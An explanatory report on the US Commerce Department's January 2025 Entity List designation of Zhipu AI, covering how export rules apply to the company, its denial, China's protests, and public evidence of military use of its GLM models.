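# The January 2025 US Entity List designation of Zhipu AI and the company's denial

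## Zhipu and the Entity List before January 2025

On January 15, 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding the Chinese AI developer Zhipu AI and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that may not receive items under US export rules without a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces those rules, said in the press release *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that it listed the ten companies because they advance China's military modernization through AI research. Zhipu replied the same day that the decision lacked a factual basis and would not materially affect its business.

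### The company at the end of 2024

Computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu (in full, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology) in 2019, and the company grew out of research at the university. The Wire China called it the oldest and largest of China's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars.

Zhipu's main products are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which it sells under the name GLM. The company described its technical history in its statement of January 15, which the newsletter Geopolitechs, in *Zhipu AI*, printed in Chinese and English. Work on GLM began in 2020. In 2022 Zhipu released GLM-130B, an open-source model trained on Chinese and English, with 130 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released ChatGLM, a conversational model of similar scale, in 2023, followed in 2024 by GLM-4 and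 GLM-4-Plus, which it described as measured against the world's leading systems. By then Zhipu was selling access to its models through an online platform and running a consumer assistant, Zhipu Qingyan, which it said had helped tens of millions of people in China.

TechCentral (2025), carrying a Bloomberg report, put Zhipu's 2024 valuation at close to $3 billion and its December funding round at about $410 million, and named the internet groups Tencent and Alibaba among its backers. Investment funds of the Beijing city government and of Haidian, the district where Zhipu has its offices, also bought stakes during 2024, as did Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco. A week before Zhipu's Entity List designation, the US Defense Department added Tencent to a separate list of companies associated with the Chinese military.

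Zhipu was also the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that 16 AI developers made at a government summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The signatories agreed to publish how they would assess severe risks from their most capable models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits set in advance. The commitments do not cover sales to armed forces, so Zhipu's signature is little evidence for or against the American charge.

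### Which goods the list affects

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs. The grounds for listing have since grown much wider, but the basic effect is the same. A listing adds a licence requirement to items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology. Its reach therefore depends on which items are subject to the EAR.

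BIS's *Part 734* defines "subject to the EAR" as covering anything physically in the United States and anything of US origin anywhere in the world. A laptop made in Texas and resold by a dealer in Singapore remains subject to the rules.

Foreign-made goods can fall under the EAR in two ways, the first of which is through their US content. For most destinations, including China, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled US components or software make up more than 25% of its value. A $100,000 server assembled in Malaysia would be subject to the EAR on this ground if it contained $30,000 of controlled US parts, but not if it contained $20,000. The threshold is zero for some sensitive items.

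The other route is US technology. Some products contain no American parts but are made using American designs or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from American technology. These are "direct products" under the EAR, and some need a licence even when shipped between foreign countries. This matters greatly for semiconductors because chip factories outside the United States rely heavily on American machines and design software.

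Published research and most published software are not subject to the EAR, so an AI company on the Entity List can still read American conference papers and use open-source programming libraries. These make up much of the material that AI developers work with.

A listing applies to the legal entity it names. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) says that the restrictions do not automatically extend to separately incorporated affiliates, though a listed company may not use one as a front. This is why BIS named nine Zhipu subsidiaries individually.

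### Licences and footnotes

Each entry on the list states which items need a licence and how officials will review applications. The most common policy, and the one BIS applied to Zhipu, is a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. This is not an absolute ban, but suppliers would be unwise to plan on getting a licence. Some other entries have more lenient terms, such as case-by-case review.

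Some entries also carry footnote 4, which applies a broader direct-product rule to the listed company. Under this rule, a foreign-made item needs a licence if two conditions are met. The item must be the product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the listed company is a party to the deal or that the item will go into something the company makes, buys or orders. For example, a Taiwanese factory might use American machines to make a processor that is not powerful enough to fall under any special chip control. A footnote 4 listing would probably restrict its sale to the listed company, while a plain listing might not. The Zhipu entries, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), have no footnote 4, although Geopolitechs reported that they did.

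### What BIS has to believe

BIS listed Zhipu under the EAR's *§ 744.11 License requirements*, which allows a listing when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

Any one of these is enough for a listing. BIS can list a company that has done nothing objectionable if the facts indicate a significant risk that it will. That risk may come from circumstances outside the company's control, such as a government that keeps American inspectors from checking where goods end up. A denial that covers only past conduct therefore does not fully address the test.

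The regulation includes five examples of conduct that could justify a listing:

- supporting people engaged in terrorism
- strengthening the armed forces of governments that the State Department has designated as sponsors of terrorism
- making or supplying conventional weapons against US interests
- obstructing American checks on the use of exported goods
- creating a risk of export violations

AI research for China's military does not obviously match any of them. In legal terms this hardly matters, because the list is only illustrative.

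BIS chose this breadth deliberately. When it created the test in *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports to Entities Acting* (2008), it responded to comments on a draft from companies and others. Some wanted narrower examples, and one asked BIS to exempt firms that were obeying the laws of their own countries. BIS rejected both requests and added that the conduct behind a listing need not break US law or involve any item subject to the EAR. An Entity List designation is therefore a judgment about risk to American interests, which is much weaker than a finding that a company has committed an offence.

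### Getting on the list, and getting off

The End-User Review Committee decides which entities to add to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency may propose an addition, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all its members agree to wait. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

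Adding a party to the list takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. BIS gave no reason for the difference when it published these procedures in 2008. Presumably the government preferred to err on the side of keeping a risky party listed. Other departments can outvote a single department that opposes adding a company, but a single department can hold up a removal unless someone higher up overrules it.

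A listed company may request removal at any time by writing to the committee's chair in English, giving its reasons and attaching supporting documents. BIS reviews the request internally before passing it to the committee, which then has 30 days to decide. The restrictions remain in force until the committee agrees to the removal and a notice appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The company cannot file an administrative appeal against a refusal. In *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, a law-review comment on the Entity List, Moloney (2025) complains of prolonged delays and urges BIS to rewrite its regulations with a more accurate timetable for removals.

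BIS may remove a party that has stopped the activities in question and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk. These grounds suit a company that has changed its conduct better than one that denies the conduct took place. A company that denies it can still use the removal procedure to argue that the committee got its facts wrong, and BIS cited this option in 2008 as a safeguard against mistaken listings.

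Diplomacy can also affect Entity List decisions. According to the Federal Register, the committee removed three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organisations in the same rule that listed Zhipu. Its explanation focused on energy cooperation and the partnership between the United States and India.

### Evidence that stays private

BIS must have "articulable" facts to list a company, but it does not have to make them public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now underlies the list, lets BIS add parties by final rule without prior notice or public comment. Two of the commenters in 2008 proposed that a company be told of the case against it and allowed to respond before the committee acted. BIS rejected this, saying that a listed company could apply for removal afterwards, or appeal if officials refused a particular licence. Another commenter, who had worked on licence reviews inside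 the government, said that much of the intelligence was poor or out of date, and wanted the committee to use only recent reports certified by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS rejected that too, saying that it would restrict the committee arbitrarily.

Published notices tend to be short as a result. Moloney observes that they often lack a detailed explanation of why the committee saw a security concern, and recommends that it give listed parties fact-based reasons. A brief notice is therefore weak evidence of how strong BIS's evidence is, since the agency may hold a great deal that it will not disclose, or rather little.

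The courts seldom find out which. Judge Katsas (2022) wrote the federal appeals court in Washington's leading opinion in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, a case about a Xinjiang spinning mill that BIS had listed over forced labour, an accusation the mill disputed. Because the 2018 statute exempts listings from the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions, the mill had to show that the department had plainly broken a clear and mandatory command from Congress, and it failed to do so. The mill also argued that the notice contained no specific and articulable facts. Katsas doubted that a breach of the department's own regulations could support such a claim, and held that the argument would fail even if it could.

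Freedom-of-information law offers an indirect way to seek the evidence behind a listing. In 2023, a law firm acting for the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC requested the proposal that led the committee to list the company, and it later sued for access (WorldECR, 2025). In October 2025, a federal judge ruled that BIS had not adequately justified withholding the proposal. The judge did not order BIS to publish the evidence, but the case shows that a written proposal existed and that the government's reasons for secrecy can be challenged.

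### The chips China could not buy anyway

US export controls restricted Zhipu's access to the best AI chips more than two years before the company was added to the Entity List. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export chips to any buyer in China if they exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. This cut off Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard processors for training large models. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections, to stay within the limits. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and measured chips by total processing power and by processing power relative to their size, which extended the requirement to the A800 and H800. Nvidia then produced a weaker chip, the H20, which Chinese companies could still buy at the end of 2024.

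These controls have their own direct-product rule, so they cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. They therefore applied to an H100 made in Taiwan even though Zhipu's entries had no footnote 4.

The listing could add restrictions only on what the chip controls still allowed: less powerful processors, ordinary servers, commercial software and technical support, where these were subject to the EAR. Some of this is important to a company training large models, but much of it can be replaced. Any later shortage of top-end chips at Zhipu would probably have occurred even without the listing.

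## What the January 2025 rule says and requires

BIS listed Zhipu through a four-page final rule. The rule appeared in the Federal Register (volume 90, page 4617) and took effect on January 16, 2025, the day after the announcement. Goods already on their way to a newly listed company on January 16 could still be delivered under the old terms until February 18, but everything else needed a licence immediately.

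The rule added 11 entities, all in China. One is Zhipu, which BIS listed as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with the aliases Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology. Nine others are companies in the Zhipu group, five of them in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS did not explain how the ten are related, but most have "Zhipu" in their names, and two of the others have addresses in the parent company's office building. Zhipu's statement, which Geopolitechs printed, also referred to "Zhipu and its subsidiaries".

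BIS listed the eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics (also known as RSLaser), for a different reason. It said the company was helping to develop lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, for advanced Chinese chip factories.

### A one-sentence reason

BIS gave its reason for listing the ten Zhipu companies in one sentence, writing that they advance the modernization of China's armed forces by developing and integrating "advanced artificial intelligence research". The next sentence adds only that this activity is contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests, the conclusion the regulation requires.

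BIS named no contract, military customer, product or date. It also did not say what Zhipu's research is being integrated into, which could be weapons, planning software or commercial products that the army buys. It gave the same reason for all ten companies, including Beijing Zhipu Qingyan, which shares its name with the group's consumer chatbot.

BIS nevertheless made a stronger accusation than the legal test required. It could have listed Zhipu for a significant risk of future conduct, but it wrote in the present tense that these companies "advance" military modernization, alleging that the conduct was already happening.

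A press summary that says Zhipu "worked with the military" goes beyond the rule's wording. An AI company could advance a country's military modernization through a direct contract with its armed forces, but it could also do so without any dealings with them, for example by releasing a model that army engineers then adapt. Reuters was more careful in a report that Malay Mail carried on January 16, saying only that BIS added Zhipu for advancing military modernization through advanced AI research.

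BIS was a little more specific about the lithography company. It identified a technology and the kind of factory that would use it, and said that China would produce advanced chips for military use as a result. It didn't give a comparable explanation of how Zhipu's research reaches the military.

In BIS's press release, Alan Estevez, the Under Secretary of Commerce who ran the bureau, called the Entity List "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior" and said that the additions showed there were consequences for supporting China's military modernization. He contrasted them with the same rule's removal of Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, which he presented as an incentive for countries to work with the United States. BIS justified the Indian removals over several paragraphs. Neither Estevez nor BIS, in the rule, said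 which behaviour Zhipu should change, which is odd if the aim was to shape behaviour.

### The Sophgo rule and the footnote 4 error

BIS listed another 16 companies the same day in a separate rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Most of them belong to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Malay Mail, a chip that Sophgo had ordered from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC matched one found in an AI processor made by Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

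Some press reports gave a figure of 27 new listings, which combines two rules. The Zhipu rule has 11 entries, all in China, and the Sophgo rule has 14 in China and two in Singapore. Only ten of the 27 entries concern Zhipu.

BIS gave a fuller reason for the Sophgo listings. It said the companies support the development of advanced chips that further China's work on advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and high-tech surveillance. It also said they supply Chinese public security agencies and might divert goods to Huawei. These statements are not published evidence, but they identify a type of customer and a specific company, and the Zhipu rule does neither.

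The two rules also differ in legal reach. Only the Sophgo entries carry footnote 4 and cite the provision behind it, § 734.9(e)(2) of the EAR, while the Zhipu entries cite only § 744.11. The mistake in Geopolitechs probably arose because the two rules ran back to back in the same issue of the Federal Register.

The difference matters for foreign-made chips that are not powerful enough to fall under the general chip controls. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a South Korean factory that makes ordinary memory chips on American machines would need a US licence to supply a server manufacturer if it knew that Sophgo had ordered the servers. If Zhipu had ordered them, the factory probably wouldn't need one, unless the chips contained enough controlled US parts to be subject to the EAR for that reason.

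A third rule released that day made it harder for any Chinese company to obtain advanced chips by understating their performance. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) describes a broader licence requirement for chip factories and packaging companies. They could avoid it if a designer that BIS trusted vouched for the chip's performance, if an approved packaging company checked its transistor count, or if the factory packaged the chip itself outside China and verified the count. This rule affected Zhipu's possible suppliers whether or not Zhipu was on the Entity List.

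The Entity List rule came in the last week of the Biden administration, two days after the government published the AI diffusion rule, a plan to control the spread of advanced AI worldwide. Donald Trump took office on January 20, and outgoing officials presumably wanted both measures in place before they left. The timing doesn't show how long the committee had been considering Zhipu or how good its evidence was.

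### Selling Zhipu a server or software

In its published answers to exporters, BIS says that Americans may still do business with companies on the Entity List, though it regards every such transaction as a "red flag" that calls for caution. Sending a listed company an item subject to the EAR requires a licence. The effect of Zhipu's listing therefore depends on what is being transferred and whether Zhipu is sending or receiving it.

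An American supplier needs a licence to sell Zhipu an ordinary server. Zhipu's entries cover "all items subject to the EAR". According to BIS's guidance page *Entity List*, this phrase includes "EAR99" items, the residual category for goods too ordinary to appear on the control list, so the licence requirement also applies to goods such as American office chairs.

Exporters can often rely on licence exceptions, which are standing permissions for certain kinds of shipment. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, exporters cannot use them for a listed company unless its entry allows them, and Zhipu's entries allow none. A supplier would therefore have to apply for a licence, and officials would review the application under a presumption of denial.

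The licence requirement applies whether Zhipu is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, so a seller cannot avoid it by going through someone else. It also covers transfers within China. For example, a Shanghai dealer with American servers in its warehouse would need a US licence to sell one to Zhipu.

The same goes for commercial software that Zhipu would download and install, unless the software is publicly available in a way that takes it outside the EAR. But BIS concluded in a 2014 advisory opinion that letting customers use a program in the cloud is not an export of software if they do not download it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). On that reasoning, an American firm might need a licence to send Zhipu a copy of a program but not to sell Zhipu an online subscription. The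 firm could not be certain, because BIS's opinions respond to particular facts and were never meant to cover every arrangement.

### Nvidia's H20

Exports of the most powerful AI chips to Zhipu were already restricted before the January 2025 rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced computing items to any company headquartered in China, even if they are delivered to an office abroad. Zhipu could not have avoided the licence requirement by having H100s delivered to an overseas subsidiary.

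Most Chinese buyers could still get the H20 without a licence in January 2025, but whether a sale to Zhipu required one depended on where the chip came from. An H20 shipped from the United States was subject to the EAR, like the server, and so required a licence that officials would probably refuse.

However, Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan, and an H20 might travel from there to China without passing through the United States. The direct-product rule for advanced chips would not make it subject to the EAR, because the H20 fell below the rule's thresholds. Footnote 4 probably would have, if BIS had applied it to Zhipu. Without it, whether the H20 was subject to the EAR would depend mainly on whether its controlled US content exceeded the 25% limit.

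The text of the January rule did not clearly bar all H20 chip sales to Zhipu. A supplier might well still have refused an order, because a mistake could bring civil or criminal penalties and any non-public software or technical help sent from the United States could need a separate licence.

### Renting computing power

Zhipu could also try to use chips without buying them, by running programs over the internet on someone else's machines. In 2008 a company asked whether the EAR covered this kind of service, known as cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. Sending the customer non-public software or manuals to help it use the service could still be an export.

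In January 2025, an American cloud company could generally rent computing power to Zhipu without a licence, even on chips it could not have shipped to Beijing. Latham & Watkins note that the chip controls generally did not stop Chinese users from remotely using chips in the United States or in other countries where the chips could lawfully be located. For a company that trains large models, this gap was far more important than any gap involving office servers.

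There were exceptions for particularly dangerous uses. The 2009 opinion warned that Americans could need a licence to provide a service if they knew it would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities. BIS (2025) said in a May policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies that Americans might need a licence to provide support if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

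"Military modernization", the reason BIS gave for listing Zhipu, is broader than either of those uses. The listing alone would therefore probably not show that a cloud provider had the necessary knowledge, although the provider could not ignore other warning signs. Since November 19, 2026, a new rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

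### Using Zhipu's models in the United States

The Entity List does not prohibit Americans from downloading Zhipu's open-weight GLM models and running them at home or at work. Downloading a model brings it into the United States, and BIS says it has no jurisdiction over imports. Other agencies' restrictions could still apply.

Paying Zhipu for access to a model is also allowed. BIS says a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed company, and the EAR do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers to it. It is illegal to finance a shipment knowing that it violates the rules, but a chatbot subscription is not normally connected to such a shipment.

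American customers risk breaking the rule through what they send to Zhipu. BIS warns that source code or technology subject to the EAR may need a licence before it is released to a listed company, even when the recipient is a company employee visiting the United States. An engineer who shares an employer's unpublished code with Zhipu's support staff to fix a problem could therefore be making an unlicensed export. Pasting the same code into a chatbot that runs on Zhipu's servers might also be one.

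Joint research is less likely to need a licence if everyone involved intends to publish it. In an answer about listed universities, BIS says that the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR, so a collaboration limited to such research does not need a licence for them. The same reasoning should cover an American academic writing a paper with Zhipu's researchers. It would not necessarily cover unpublished data the academic supplied to the project, and it would no longer apply if either side restricted publication of the results.

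## Zhipu's denial, Beijing's protest and the public evidence

Zhipu responded to the listing on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform, with a statement of five short paragraphs dated January 15, 2025. Geopolitechs, which published the full text, reported that the statement came out late at night. Zhipu wrote that BIS "intends to add" it to the Entity List, probably because the rule did not take effect until the next day.

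### What Zhipu denied

Zhipu said it strongly opposed the decision, "which lacks factual basis", but did not say which fact BIS had got wrong. BIS had alleged that Zhipu advances China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu could hardly dispute that it does such research, since two of the five paragraphs in its statement described its research and products. It must have been disputing the military claim, but it never mentioned the military or explained what BIS had alleged.

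The denial could therefore mean that Zhipu has never worked for the armed forces, that it has done some work for them but nothing that amounts to "modernization", or simply that BIS had no good evidence. Zhipu did not say which it meant, and it offered no evidence of its own, such as a breakdown of its customers.

The chip designer Sophgo was more specific when it denied ever doing business with Huawei, a claim that an investigator could in principle disprove. But Sophgo had an easier task, because its accusers had named Huawei, while BIS gave Zhipu no customer or contract to deny. Zhipu could still have said that it does not sell to the armed forces. Its silence on this is only weak evidence that it does, since a Chinese company with government shareholders might not want to distance itself publicly from the army.

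Zhipu then claimed that the listing would not materially affect its business because it has "end-to-end core large-model technologies". The Chinese phrase refers to all the steps in making a model. Zhang (2025) translated it as having "all the core tech it needs" in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

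This claim covers software and know-how, but not processors, which Zhipu has to get from other companies. Zhipu's prediction may have been right because the earlier chip controls had left little for the listing to restrict, but Zhipu did not give that reason. Self-sufficiency does not answer the accusation, since an army would presumably prefer a supplier that foreign governments cannot cut off.

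Zhipu ended its statement by promising to keep taking part in what the Chinese text calls global AI "competition", while following the highest safety standards and principles of fairness, transparency and sustainability. A promise about safety standards would not rule out military customers. Zhipu was probably addressing foreign customers and research partners, who had the most reason to worry. Two days after the statement, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and to Zhipu's work with foreign partners.

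Zhipu does not appear to have sued over the listing. The court's decision against the Xinjiang spinning mill gave Zhipu little reason to expect to win. It is harder to tell whether Zhipu has asked to be removed from the list, because companies send these requests to the End-User Review Committee privately.

### Beijing's protest

China's Ministry of Commerce issued a protest on January 15, which Geopolitechs translated in full. The ministry complained about measures from the Biden administration's last weeks: tighter semiconductor controls, restrictions on Chinese software and hardware in cars, a security review of drones, additions to a US list of "notorious markets", and sanctions on "multiple Chinese companies". It did not name Zhipu or mention AI. The phrase "multiple Chinese companies" could include Zhipu, but it could equally mean the companies that Washington had listed earlier in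 the month.

The ministry may not have known about Zhipu's listing when it wrote the protest, so it would be wrong to treat the protest as an official rebuttal of the charge against Zhipu. Global Times' *MOFCOM blasts Biden admin's last-minute trade restrictions* (2025) is timestamped 11:16 p.m. If that is Beijing time, it was 10:16 a.m. in Washington on the day BIS announced the listing.

The ministry's arguments were also general, and none concerned whether Zhipu helps the military. It said the United States was using "so-called national security" as a pretext, infringing the rights of Chinese companies, and threatening global supply chains. It called this economic coercion and said sanctions would only make China more self-reliant.

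The ministry also said that many American companies opposed some of the measures. Wang (2025) gave an example in *Ministry slams latest US trade restrictions*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, had warned on January 6 against making "such a swift and significant shift in policy" during a presidential transition. The association was objecting to the AI diffusion rule, not to any company's listing.

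The week before, the ministry had addressed military allegations more directly in protests about other companies. On January 7 it objected to the addition of 11 Chinese firms to the Entity List on what it called "so-called military-related grounds", and accused Washington of abusing export controls, according to Xinhua's *China opposes addition of 11 firms in U.S. 'entity list'* (2025). Xinhua's *China opposes US listing certain Chinese firms as 'military companies'* (2025) reports that on January 8 the ministry responded to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies by calling US accusations against China's "military-civilian integration strategy" groundless. This second protest gives Beijing's view of an argument that Zhipu's critics also use.

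The Foreign Ministry took much the same position on January 16. When AFP asked about the new chip controls, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun referred to the Commerce Ministry's position and added that China had lodged "strong protests" with the United States, which he accused of "overstretching the concept of national security". The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2025*, does not mention Zhipu.

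China also put seven American companies, including the weapons maker Anduril, on its own "unreliable entity list" on January 14, and four more on January 15. This barred them from trading with China or making new investments there, and barred their senior managers from entering the country. China gave arms sales to Taiwan as the reason in its official notices, and it took the first step a day before BIS announced Zhipu's listing. Geopolitechs nevertheless presented both steps as part of China's response to Biden's sanctions.

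On January 16 the Commerce Ministry announced provisional duties on an industrial plastic from the United States and elsewhere, and reported preliminary findings against PVH, an American clothing company. Both came from investigations it opened in 2024. The ministry also suggested it might restrict exports of more strategic materials and investigate cheap American chips. It did not link any of this to Zhipu.

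The ministry defended Chinese AI companies in more detail in July 2026, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, it said the accusations "lack factual basis", the phrase Zhipu had used. This time it gave reasons, including that Chinese companies had released their models too soon after the American ones for copying to be likely. It has published no comparable argument about Zhipu and the military.

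### State money and foreign governments

The accusation can be checked only against public evidence, which is strongest on Zhipu's ties to the Chinese state. In June 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, described those ties in its newsletter post *Chinese Progress at the Front*. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*, OpenAI said Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state investment and had strong links with the government and state-owned firms.

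The $1.4 billion figure needs some caution because Zhipu raised only about $1.15 billion from all its investors, including private ones, before it sold shares to the public in January 2026. OpenAI may have counted money that state funds had promised but not paid, or support other than share purchases. The state has clearly invested, since Beijing's city and district funds bought stakes in Zhipu, but state ownership does not show that the company has sold anything to the army.

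Zhipu's customers included governments and state-owned enterprises in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, according to OpenAI's account in Reuters' *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push* (2025). Zhipu was offering them "sovereign" language models, which a government can control itself, and private hardware supplied in partnership with Huawei. OpenAI said Zhipu wanted to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before Western rivals could.

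OpenAI is one of those rivals. It wrote in the post that some Chinese media were calling Zhipu's offer China's answer to OpenAI for Countries, its own programme for governments. OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in making Zhipu's contracts sound threatening, though that doesn't make its account of them false. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

OpenAI described government business, with no sign that any of it was military. A ministry in Kenya, for example, might use a language model to answer questions about taxes. Huawei's involvement is a more natural worry for American officials, since Huawei is also on the Entity List, but selling hardware with Huawei is not the same as working for China's armed forces. BIS cannot have relied on OpenAI's post, which came out five months after the listing.

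### Military use of Zhipu's models

The best public evidence for the accusation concerns the use of Zhipu's models, perhaps without the company's involvement. The security company Recorded Future studied how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses generative AI for intelligence work, drawing on military newspapers, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and material from defence contractors. *Artificial Eyes*, its report, concludes that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" built intelligence tools on a mixture of Chinese and foreign models. It names Zhipu among the probable Chinese sources, along with DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and Alibaba Cloud.

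If the researchers are right, people working for China's military have used Zhipu's technology, but that does not show that Zhipu sold them anything or knew about it. The researchers also named Meta and OpenAI among the foreign developers whose models the PLA and defence industry had very likely used, and presumably neither company had agreed to help. The researchers cautioned that they had not checked the technical claims in their sources and that companies selling these tools have an incentive to exaggerate. They could not say how far the PLA would integrate generative AI into its intelligence work.

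The Chinese journal article *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025; roughly, "Exploring the use of large language models in military information services") gives a more concrete example. Researchers tested ChatGLM2-6B, a small model in the family Zhipu developed with Tsinghua, as a way to help officers and soldiers turn specialised military material into news items and other official documents. They collected more than 500 pieces of military news from open sources and set up the model to look up relevant items before writing. They concluded that the approach was feasible.

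This ties a GLM model directly to army work, but the case is modest. The researchers tested the system for drafting documents and did not report that any unit had adopted it. They credited the model to Tsinghua and did not mention help from Zhipu in their summary. They would not have needed any, because ChatGLM2-6B is an open-weight model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. A military office could download it once and use it without further contact with the company.

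Chinese researchers have done the same with an American model. In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) further trained Meta's LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another LLaMA-based model, on standard measures of how closely its answers matched reference answers. Two of the institutions behind the paper belong to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. This is better evidence of military involvement than the GLM experiment, but it is a poor reason to say that Meta works for the PLA.

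Procurement records would be stronger evidence because they can show who sold what to whom, and such records exist for some other companies. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes DataExa, a Xiamen firm whose customers include the PLA's ground forces and the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. The newsletter reproduces a procurement document for a training platform that DataExa supplied. In March 2026, DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw. A company with this kind of record would struggle to claim that an accusation of helping the military had no factual basis.

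DeepSeek, one of Zhipu's main Chinese competitors, also appears in such records. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, used military procurement documents to show that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek's systems. But the documents may only show that a contractor installed an open-weight model, which it could do without DeepSeek's involvement.

Comparable documents naming Zhipu or GLM are hard to find. This is only slight evidence in Zhipu's favour, because military buyers do not have to publish every contract and a contractor could build GLM into its own product without disclosing it. Published records can also overstate what the military has. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records on military AI but could not establish whether all the products had been built, and it warned that a patent does not necessarily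 describe a working system.

### Would the argument cover every Chinese AI developer?

Even without evidence of a contract, someone defending the listing can argue that a good general-purpose model is useful to an army whatever its developer intended. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied the PLA's published requests for AI systems. Its paper, *China's Military AI Wish List*, describes requests for tools that would use open-source data to support strategic decisions, as well as tools for tactical decisions such as targeting. A language model that can summarise market news for a bank can also summarise foreign news for an intelligence officer, though it would be much less useful for guiding a missile.

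Chinese policy makes this kind of transfer more likely. A separate CSET report describes how the government's "military-civil fusion" strategy encourages the PLA and state-owned defence companies to work more closely with civilian firms. Zhipu has capable models and state shareholders, so the PLA could plausibly get its help. A significant risk is enough for a listing, so BIS could probably build a case on this basis without proof of a sale.

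But the same reasoning would cover almost every serious AI developer in China. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also make capable models, operate under the same fusion policy, and appear beside Zhipu in Recorded Future's findings. The public evidence of PLA adoption is stronger for DeepSeek than for Zhipu. If making a model available for the army to download is enough, the argument also covers developers outside China, as the ChatBIT paper shows. Zhang reported in January 2025 that users worldwide had downloaded Zhipu's open models more than 30 million times, and Zhipu could not have known what most of those users were doing with them.

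Some Chinese commentators offered a different explanation for the choice of Zhipu. Geopolitechs quoted a WeChat blogger who thought Washington wanted to hold back a young competitor. Washington could have had both motives, since a more capable company is also more useful to an army. But the blogger had no evidence of what the committee had discussed.

Capability and military-civil fusion cannot explain why BIS picked Zhipu in January 2025 and not, say, Alibaba Cloud, because the same argument applies to many companies. State investment might be part of the reason, but BIS did not mention it. BIS could still have been right about Zhipu, since an agency can list one company out of many that meet its test, and BIS may have had specific evidence that it kept private.

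Whether the accusation against Zhipu is true also depends on what "advance" means. If it is enough that people working for the military have used a company's models, the accusation is probably true, as it would be for several of Zhipu's competitors. If it means that Zhipu knowingly supplies the armed forces or does research for them, no known public document confirms or refutes this.

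## Zhipu's growth and US policy since the listing

Zhipu repeated its prediction in its prospectus of December 30, 2025, before selling shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. It had to warn investors in the prospectus about anything likely to damage the company, and a false statement there could have had serious consequences. The directors said that the Entity List designation had caused no material harm and that they expected none in the near future. The company's sanctions lawyers agreed.

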